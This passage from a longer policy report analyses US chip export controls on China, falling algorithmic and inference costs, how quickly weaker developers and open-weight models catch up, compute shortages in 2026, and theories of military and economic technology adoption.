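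It is hard to estimate total smuggling from this case, because the charges are unproven and prosecutors can only charge people whom investigators have found. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a separate case in which prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals in November 2025 with smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. A rise in prosecutions could result from more smuggling or better enforcement. Nvidia's chief executive said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but outside experts doubted this even before these cases.

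### Rented access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally use chips they were not allowed to import, as long as the chips stayed in another country. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If capacity inside China doubled during 2027, remote capacity would have to triple for its share to rise that much. The November rule should slow that growth if BIS can enforce it.

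Rented chips are probably more important to the leading developers than the average suggests. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim alone does not establish whether the companies rented the chips legally or obtained them another way.

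The United States can interrupt a rental more easily than it can recover a smuggled chip. Soon after BIS announced the November rule, Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips in Indonesia and suspended talks on other deals. Foreign data centres need American permission to keep buying Nvidia's chips, so they have a strong reason to comply. A rental also provides computing power only while it lasts, so ending rentals now still deprives Chinese developers of future access, although they would have had less compute in the meantime if the United States had stopped rentals in 2023.

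### Effects on China's computing power and models

China's shortage of computing power is well documented. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026 is about half the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also have older Nvidia chips, other domestic chips and rented capacity, so their total is larger. But they would have little reason to lease chips in Indonesia, or accept the conditions attached to an American licence, if they could buy enough chips at home.

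Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the new rule would set back companies across China and could slow the development of their next AI models in the short term. A company has less reason to exaggerate such harm to its own shareholders than to a government it is lobbying.

The controls' effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap between open-weight models and the best American ones, though the leading American developers stayed ahead. This could mean that the controls have failed, or that Moonshot would have caught up entirely with more chips. If DePue is right about Blackwell chips, K3 may also depend on hardware that the controls were meant to keep from China.

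How far behind a developer is also depends on factors other than chips. MiniMax's budget for R&D compute is a small fraction of OpenAI's, and some of that gap may reflect a shortage of investors rather than of chips. Chinese developers can use distillation to follow the leaders with less compute. The controls could therefore cause a large gap in computing power but a much smaller one in capability.

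### The case that controls work slowly

Supporters of the controls can argue that the effects take years to appear because buyers start with stockpiles and find gaps in the rules. The best evidence is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States restricted in December 2024. Two years later, Chinese stockpiles are running out, and HBM supply is the main limit on Huawei's output.

This evidence is unusually strong because it connects a particular rule to a particular shortage and doesn't require guessing what Chinese AI companies would have achieved without the controls. Limits on chipmaking machines appear to be working similarly. Without EUV machines, China's best factories remain well behind TSMC's.

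Controls can also have a greater effect as the leading chips improve. China's best chips may get better every year and still fall further behind Nvidia's, as Epoch AI expects them to by 2028. In the 1990s, the computers available outside American control improved so quickly that the United States had to keep relaxing its limits. Huawei's chips have not yet created the same pressure to relax controls.

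### The case that controls speed up self-sufficiency

Opponents argue that the controls give Chinese suppliers customers they used to lack. When Chinese chipmakers could freely buy ASML's lithography machines, the Chinese supplier SMEE had few customers and little chance to improve its own machines. Aishengna, which employs some of SMEE's former staff, should find buyers more easily.

The same may be true of AI chips. DeepSeek, which once gave up on training a model with Huawei's chips, now plans to train its V5 model, due in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. If DeepSeek succeeds, other developers will find the chips easier to use, and Nvidia may never win those customers back.

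This is good evidence that the controls have changed what Chinese companies plan to buy, but weaker evidence that the controls will increase what Chinese factories can produce. Most large Chinese technology companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's software for training, and V5 is not finished.

The argument is also stronger for some controls than for others. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but demand does not limit Huawei's output in 2026. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, allowing H200 sales would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's production. Strong demand matters more in the longer term, because it encourages investment in memory factories and machines that take years to build. Controls on those machines make that investment less productive.

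The controls may therefore leave China with less computing power in 2026, but more in 2036, than it would have had without them. A government that expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive could reasonably accept that tradeoff, while one that expects a long competition might not.

### Why the dispute remains open

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. Comparing China before and after October 2022 does not show this, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and demand for AI chips then rose around the world. Chinese companies would probably have invested more in chips even without the controls. China had also been trying to replace foreign machines for years, as SMEE's 2011 prototype shows.

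Comparisons between parts of the Chinese industry are also hard to interpret. Chinese suppliers have won a much larger share of China's market for etching machines than of its market for lithography machines, but this doesn't show that tighter controls fail to speed up replacement. Governments restrict lithography most tightly because it is so hard to copy, so progress there would have been slow even without controls.

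An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the missing information. Suppose that controls deprive China of 4 million H100-equivalents of imported chips in the first year, and that domestic output starts at 500,000 and doubles every year under the controls. The table gives how many years pass before a year's extra domestic output exceeds that year's lost imports.

| Growth of domestic output without controls | Lost imports stay at 4 million a year | Lost imports grow by 50% a year |
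|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% a year | 6 years | 11 years |

Domestic output doubles every year in all four cases, so an observer could not tell them apart. Yet the answer ranges from four years to eleven, depending on how fast output would have grown without controls and how many chips China would have imported, neither of which can be observed. Even then, China would need longer to make up for all the computing power it had lost in the earlier years. If the controls on memory and machines kept domestic output from growing any faster than it would have without controls, there would be no extra output.

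When sales of the H200 were permitted, researchers could have tested whether Chinese companies bought fewer domestic chips once they had an alternative, but too few H200s arrived. The November 2026 rule may allow another test, since it restricts a large source of computing power from a known date. However, if Congress passes the defence bill, new limits on chips and machines will follow soon afterwards, and it will be hard to tell which restriction caused any change in Chinese models or investment.

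## How fast do falling costs open a technology to more people?

Export controls can limit how much computing power a country has, but the amount needed for any given AI capability falls every year. Most estimates are that it falls several-fold a year, though they vary widely. At those rates, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need roughly one to four years to match what the leader can do today, and less if someone publishes a model's weights. The leader benefits from the same improvements, so a technology can spread to many more people without the leader losing its advantage.

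### Why costs fall

Producers learn by producing, and in many industries the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total past output doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. These savings depend on sales, so a product that few people buy may stay expensive.

Better hardware lowers costs for everyone who can buy it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Better methods let the same hardware do more, and the gains from hardware and methods multiply. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

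The computation needed for a new capability may fall fastest before anyone notices. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That figure excludes progress made before AlexNet. Reaching the same accuracy with much older methods would have taken vastly more computation, so most of the improvement came before the capability existed.

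Followers can also copy from leaders, which spares them failed attempts. This is partly why a small American team could reproduce the Soviet gas centrifuge in 15 months. Anyone allowed to buy improved hardware can benefit from it, but a new method helps only those who learn about it, and a company can try to keep it secret.

### The falling cost of reading a genome

Genome sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA, has one of the best records of falling cost outside computing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the laboratories it funded.

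| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7 million | 1.5-fold |
| January 2008 to January 2011 | $3 million | $21,000 | 5-fold |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,200 | $500 | 1.1-fold |

The sudden fall came when the laboratories replaced their older method with machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. A forecast based on the trend from 2001 to 2007 would have put the cost of a genome in January 2011 at over $1.7 million, more than 80 times the actual figure. A forecast for 2022 based on the trend in the three years after that would have put it at far less than a cent.

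Sequencing therefore went from a government project to a routine purchase for hospitals and small laboratories, but not at a steady rate. The institute's figures also leave out much of the work of interpreting a genome, which did not get cheaper as quickly.

### How long a weaker developer has to wait

For AI, a simple formula links falling costs to access. Suppose that a capability now takes C FLOP to train, that a weaker developer can use only T FLOP, and that better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After t years the requirement is C ÷ g^t. The weaker developer can train the capability once that figure falls to T, which takes:

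t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(g)

The table shows how long two developers would have to wait. The first has a hundredth of the compute that the capability now requires. The second wants to match a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP using a single H100 chip for a year, which would cost about $17,500 to rent at $2 an hour. That run takes about 40,000 times as much computation as the chip can do in a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Wait when C/T = 100 | Wait when C/T = 40,000 |
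|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 9.6 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 5.9 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |

The gap in the last column is 400 times as large as in the one before it, but the wait is only 2.3 times as long, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the gap. Taking compute away from a weaker developer therefore delays it less than one might expect. Cutting its supply tenfold delays it by 2.1 years if g is 3, and by about seven months if g is 60.

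Cheaper hardware shortens the wait further. If the weaker developer's budget stays the same but each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, the formula becomes t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(1.5g). With a hundredfold gap and a g of 3, the wait falls from 4.2 years to 3.1.

The formula treats compute as the only obstacle. A person with one H100 would also lack the memory to train a very large model, and probably the data and experience. But a developer that can copy from a stronger model may not have to wait as long. If the trend continued until one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would probably be unable to control AI through compute at all (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*).

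### Why estimates of the yearly gain disagree

The formula's accuracy depends on g, and published estimates of g vary widely. The best-known estimate is threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and colleagues. They collected hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and used a statistical model to infer how much compute the newer methods saved.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post by the researcher Aaron Scher, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined set of tests, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had used so far to reach it. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was about 60-fold.

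Two other studies ran experiments. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared old and new methods at several small sizes and extrapolated to larger ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess.

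| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain (g) | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and methods, small models | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected methods, at the size of notable models | 2.1 | None |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining only | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 16 or 60 | 2–200 |

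The range for Ho and colleagues comes from updated data. Scher's range is for his overall guess of 20, which also draws on other studies.

The studies disagree partly because of what each leaves out. Ho and colleagues exclude post-training, which includes training in reasoning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some tests as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Studies that ignore these gains will understate recent progress. Relying on test scores may overstate it, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on those tests.

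Studies also differ in whether they measure frontier progress, which is the gain from better methods for a leader that already has the most compute, or catching up, which is how quickly others can repeat what the leader has done. Catching up is usually easier, because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. The wait in the formula is the time others need to catch up, so Scher measures the right quantity. An estimate of frontier progress would probably make the wait look too long.

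Scher's method is also very sensitive to individual models. His estimates for different scores range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, so it is more plausible that Grok 4 was inefficient.

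A critic who debated the post with Scher agreed that threefold was too low for catching up but thought Scher's figures were too high, because newer models often use more compute on each answer to make up for less training. The two disagreed much more about the method than about the result. When both forecast how far the training compute needed for a certain score would fall over the following year, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall and the critic about 13-fold.

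Statistical models have problems of their own. The one used by Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's review, whose author also worked on that study, acknowledges that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated rate of progress by a factor of up to nine, or raise it.

Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains also makes it harder to predict whether AI research could become self-accelerating. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about self-acceleration, more than all the model's other inputs combined.

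### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single value of g may not exist, because some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it largely replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder level, which takes a larger run. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of notable models in 2023, the saving was about 352-fold.

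Most other improvements each gave less than a twofold saving and helped small and large models about equally. The savings also overlapped. In a small model, multiplying the separate savings from the improvements tested, including the switch to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but using them all together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for developers at the scale of notable models. A developer using only 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than it would have gained from better hardware. If this is right, the developers that most need efficiency gains get the least from them, and applying a g measured at the frontier to a small developer underestimates its wait. With Patel and Han's g of 1.57, also measured at small scale, a developer with a hundredth of the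 necessary compute would wait about ten years.

The evidence for this effect is suggestive but thin. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the calculation for 2023 extrapolates from the results by about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had earlier looked for such an effect and judged it negligible, although their dataset was not designed to detect it. Gundlach and colleagues also found almost no such effect among the changes made to Transformers after 2017, so the gain came from a switch that nearly every developer has already made.

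For the same reason, the apparent speed of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern models appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, with no yearly gain.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Developers were rapidly increasing their compute, so they may have looked for methods that work best at large scale. Researchers who expected to have little compute might look for different methods and find some that help small models more. Developers in a country under export controls have a strong reason to search for such methods.

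Better data may be the main source of gains for small developers. Patel and Han found that improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025 cut compute needs 12-fold, while changes to the models cut them 3.7-fold. The combined saving was about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which can learn from large amounts of mixed material. They also note that much research on methods was meant to make large training runs possible rather than cheap.

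*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, also attributes most algorithmic progress to data, though it notes that new methods have recently begun to contribute more. If data is the main source, efficiency gains will spread quickly only where the datasets are public. Anyone can download the datasets that Patel and Han used, but OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and they have little reason to share it.

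### How leaders stay ahead while access spreads

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the leader's, buys better performance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for methods that need less data.

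To see how the effects work together, suppose performance rises by one point for every tenfold increase in compute, efficiency improves tenfold a year, and everyone's budget stays the same.

| Year | Leader | Smaller company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

The leader reaches level 7 in the first year, the smaller company in the third and the individual in the fifth. By then the leader is at level 11, and its lead over the others is unchanged. If the leader had also increased its spending, its lead would have grown, but the individual would still have reached level 7 in the fifth year.

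AI leaders have increased their spending, and Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Leaders also discover many of the best methods themselves and increasingly keep them secret, and some design their own chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that large training runs gain the most from new methods, falling costs favour the leaders even when everyone knows those methods.

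A leader loses its advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute can hardly do better, and its rivals catch up. The leader may still keep its customers if switching to another product is inconvenient, or if early profits have let it operate more cheaply than its rivals.

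In direct competition, even a small lead can be very valuable. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals may capture most of the profit from a price difference, and a lawyer needs only a better argument than the other side's. In these fields, a follower gains little from reaching the level the leader held two years earlier.

### When a fixed level of danger matters more

Some risks, however, depend little on who is ahead. If a model at level 7 could help someone cause a disaster, the risk depends on how many people can obtain one, even if the leaders have reached level 11. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, because these are likely to appear earliest in general-purpose models with the most compute. Society can then prepare before those capabilities spread, and the formula gives an estimate of how much time it has.

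During this period, the value of the leader's advantage depends on whether the stronger model can defend against the weaker one. In computer security it may be able to, by finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. In biology, it may not be able to find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. Pilz and colleagues want governments to act early on capabilities that favour attackers, because waiting for a technical defence might not work.

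The leading developers will not always be the first to reach a new capability. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth as much as GPT-3, which appeared in the same year. One H100 could do that in about three days. Many laboratories can already afford the compute for specialised models of this size, so any remaining barrier is data or skill.

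### Learning from a stronger model

The formula assumes that a follower trains a capability from scratch, but many followers instead train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). In an early example described by Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training it took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT.

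This apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute that Google had already spent on BERT. A follower can mostly ignore that compute because someone else supplied it, but a developer trying to reach a new capability has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation therefore helps followers catch up far more than it speeds up progress at the frontier, which helps explain why Scher's estimate is so much higher than the others.

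Distillation may also help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. Epoch AI finds this less surprising if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation, but does not claim to know how much DeepSeek used.

A leading AI developer can slow distillation by controlling who uses its model. For example, Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. But a company that sells its model's answers to millions of people will struggle to identify customers who collect them for training, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

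### Open weights and home computers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others no longer have to train a similar model themselves. They can copy the model at once, and nobody can take it back. The wait for a new capability is then the time between the release of the best closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability.

Recent estimates of this lag range from a few months to most of a year. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average at about three months on its own capabilities index. Scher's data suggests a longer lag for one score. In that data, the first model to score at least 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, dates from December 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 nine months later, in September 2025, although another open model may have reached 65 sooner. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since narrowed the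 gap.

These figures probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Leading developers test their models internally before releasing them, so their lead is longer than the time between public releases. Open models may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work. The lag also depends on a few companies' decisions. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers of strong open models stopped publishing weights, weaker developers would again have to train their own models or distil someone else's.

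The leading open models are too large to run on home computers, even though their weights are public. According to Barnett, the weights take up about one terabyte, roughly 30 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. A company or university can run such a model on a small cluster, but most individuals would have to rent the hardware.

Smaller models are catching up quickly, however. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier.

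Scher compares two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, had less than half the parameters and used about a tenth of the training compute, yet scored higher on tests. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the newer model's weights would take up about 15 gigabytes, small enough for a gaming card. In the formula, a tenfold fall in seven and a half months means a g of about 40. One pair of models from one company is weak evidence for a general rate, but it shows that gains of this size are possible outside the largest models.

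### Why cheaper tokens may not mean cheaper work

Most people will never train a model or run one at home. They pay a company to use one, usually by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Scher calculates that the price per token for a given test score fell 37-fold to 82-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results. He also cites an OpenAI estimate of 40-fold and earlier Epoch AI figures of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold for three levels of capability.

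But customers want completed tasks, and what a task costs also depends on how much text the model produces and how often it succeeds:

Cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If the price per token falls 40-fold but the new model uses eight times as many tokens with the same success rate, the task becomes only five times cheaper. A task can even become more expensive. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about as much per token as the larger model it outperformed, but it uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run.

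*The Price of Progress*, a separate 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, took the number of tokens into account and found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The study found a fall of about threefold a year after it removed the drop in hardware prices and looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this is close to the best-known estimate for training. The similarity could be a coincidence, because one figure is about using models and the other is about training them.

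A task that costs $1,000 today would cost $8 after three years if prices fell 5-fold each year, and $1 if they fell 10-fold. Scher argues that the cost of running a model is already too low to matter for many dangerous uses, and cites a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replied that cost still matters for the hardest tasks today's models can do, which often require long runs and many attempts. If both are right, cost will do little to restrain an attacker whose task is already cheap, but a customer who wants the newest and most demanding work may wait years before it becomes affordable.

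## What limits the use of a technology once it exists?

Using a technology can take far more or far fewer resources than creating it. A nuclear arsenal stays expensive for as long as a state keeps it. An AI model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and anyone who has its weights can copy them. But serving millions of people takes many chips, and a company or navy may need years to reorganise itself around a new technology. These limits slow mass use much more than they would slow one group determined to cause harm.

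### Training a model and running it

A state with nuclear weapons has to guard them, keep them in working order, maintain the missiles, submarines or aircraft that carry them, and pay trained crews. Each additional warhead also needs its own fissile material, which is scarce.

AI models are different because they need far more chips to train than to run. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar gap, with tens of thousands of chips needed to train a large model and tens to serve even the largest. Training needs so many because it has to process an enormous amount of text in a few months and repeatedly work backwards through the model to adjust the weights. Running a finished model skips that backward step, which saves memory and computation.

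The developer is the first to benefit from the gap between the number of chips needed to train a model and the number needed to run it. If one copy runs on eight chips, a company that has just trained the model on 100,000 chips can use the same chips to run 12,500 copies.

Copying the model is also easy. The largest open models have about a terabyte of weights, which fits on a portable drive and would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Barnett points out that ordinary training produces many copies, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save the model at regular intervals. A developer that deleted every copy would struggle to prove it, which is one reason he thinks governments could restrict training more easily than use.

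### How many chips a service needs

Offering an AI model as a service requires much more than running one copy. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) compares the cost of generating text with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on small and large systems. The hourly costs cover electricity and the hardware's purchase price spread over two years.

| System | Tokens per second | Cost per hour | Cost per million tokens |
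|---|---|---|---|
| One server (8 chips), 16 users | about 270 | $21 | $21 |
| One server (8 chips), 100 users | about 600 | $21 | $9.41 |
| Twelve servers (96 chips), thousands of users | about 268,000 | $252 | $0.26 |

With 100 users, the single server gives each only about six tokens a second, slower than most people read. The large system is far more efficient because each chip holds only part of the model and applies it to many users' requests at once. But it costs $4 million to $13 million and reaches the low price only if thousands of people are using it all the time. A small operator can run the same model, but pays about 80 times as much per token.

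The number of chips a service needs depends on how much its customers use it:

Chips = (users × tokens per user per day) ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 86,400 × share of capacity in use)

Suppose 100 million people each generate 10,000 tokens a day. Each chip in the large system produces 2,787 tokens a second, but is busy only half the time on average because demand varies over the day. The service then needs about 8,300 chips. On single servers with 16 users each, it would need nearly 700,000.

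Suppose the same people switch from asking questions to using agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and each person's use rises to a million tokens a day. Even with the efficient system, the service would need 830,000 chips. If those chips are similar to H100s, that is almost half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The calculation leaves out the computing needed to process what users send, which can be considerable when an agent reads long documents.

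The customers in this example are invented, but the volumes are realistic. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate of 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day for the whole world, and the agents in the example would use 100 trillion. Google alone was processing about 980 trillion a month by mid-2025. These totals are only roughly comparable because some providers count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes.

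### Shortages in 2026

Agents caused a shortage of inference capacity in early 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, business customers' and developers' use of OpenAI's programming interface rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by late March. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its chief financial officer said the company was making "very tough trades" because it lacked compute. Anthropic began limiting customers' use at peak hours.

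Anthropic's service also became less reliable. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that Anthropic's API was available 98.95 per cent of the time over 90 days, so it was down for almost 23 hours. At the 99.99 per cent that established cloud companies usually achieve, it would have been down for 13 minutes.

Chip rental prices are better evidence of a shortage than outages, which can have other causes. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) also found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

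By November the evidence was less clear. The analyst Nick Patience cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Google's Gemini. But Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic was returning rented chips, that SpaceX had cut its rental prices, and that investors were starting to worry about a glut. He adds that the new American limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips could free more of them for American developers.

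The survey results may be consistent with the return of chips. The survey counted subscription limits as well as shortages, so some companies may have used up what they had paid for. Anthropic may also have been replacing expensive chips with cheaper ones. Either way, a shortage of inference capacity can ease within months if new data centres open, so it is a weaker constraint than a shortage of the machines that make chips.

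### Why navies struggled to adopt the aircraft carrier

Some organisations can afford a technology but cannot make good use of it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In this theory, who adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much the organisation has to change. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether there is also civilian demand, which helps the technology spread. The organisational change required is large when an innovation threatens what a force sees as its main task, or the status of its leading people.

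Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first valued it mainly for launching planes that could spot targets for battleships. The navy was best at operating battleships, and its admirals had made their careers on them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack by itself.

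Aircraft carriers proved difficult to copy even after everyone understood the idea. A carrier's crew has to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had worked on it for two decades and was only beginning to become competent. Chavez notes in a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* that most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

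Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation than aircraft carriers. A state can also build up a nuclear programme gradually, and even a crude weapon makes it much more powerful, while half a carrier force adds much less.

Horowitz expects the cost of training military AI to be a barrier, but he expects trained algorithms to spread more easily because they are software. How much military organisations resist AI depends on what it is used for. Project Maven, an American programme that analyses video from drones, met little resistance because it did not change existing jobs or ranks. Large swarms of cheap drones, by contrast, would threaten the position of the pilots who run air forces. Horowitz blames such resistance for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could autonomously take off from and land on aircraft carriers.

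The theory's statistical support is open to challenge. Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing, expecting older groups to be more resistant to change. Using data on 233 terrorist groups, he found that older groups were less likely to adopt the tactic. Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that he counted a group's age from its founding to 2006 even if it had disbanded long before. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 were founded after the attacks of September 2001, and some of those may have formed intending to use it.

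Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to do so, when some may not have wanted to. When they added a measure of incentives, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replies that their measure, the number of armoured vehicles in the enemy's army, has little to do with the buildings that suicide bombers usually attack.

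The carrier case has the same problem, because many countries without carriers never had much use for them. The Soviet Union and China are the most informative examples, since both clearly wanted carriers and had the industry to build large ships. Gilli and Gilli also accept that organisational difficulty matters in general, and have found that it slows the spread of drone warfare.

### Ding on engineering skill

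In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies. He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains more than the country that invents it or dominates the newest industry. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions. In his view, the most important factor is "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give large numbers of ordinary engineers the necessary skills. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and criticises the book, and includes Ding's reply.

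In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools across its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms used computers in more industries, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding thinks the United States is also better placed than China to spread AI. He criticises American policymakers for concentrating on stopping leaks to China, and warns that turning away Chinese students would shrink the American supply of AI engineers.

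The political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory explains the past but offers little guidance, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and the benefits may take decades to appear. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many fields have patents that mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which kinds of training work, because without an answer one can always credit a country's schools after it has succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not specify this. The form of training has changed from evening lectures for mechanics to degrees in computer science, and he suggests that decentralised education systems may adapt best.

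David Kang argues instead that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because its population was much smaller. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s. That answers the claim that Japan was too small to compete, but it does not show that weak training in computing held Japan back. With only three industrial revolutions to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of skills from other differences between the countries, although Ding also tests his theory on a larger sample of countries.

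### Which limit do firms face?

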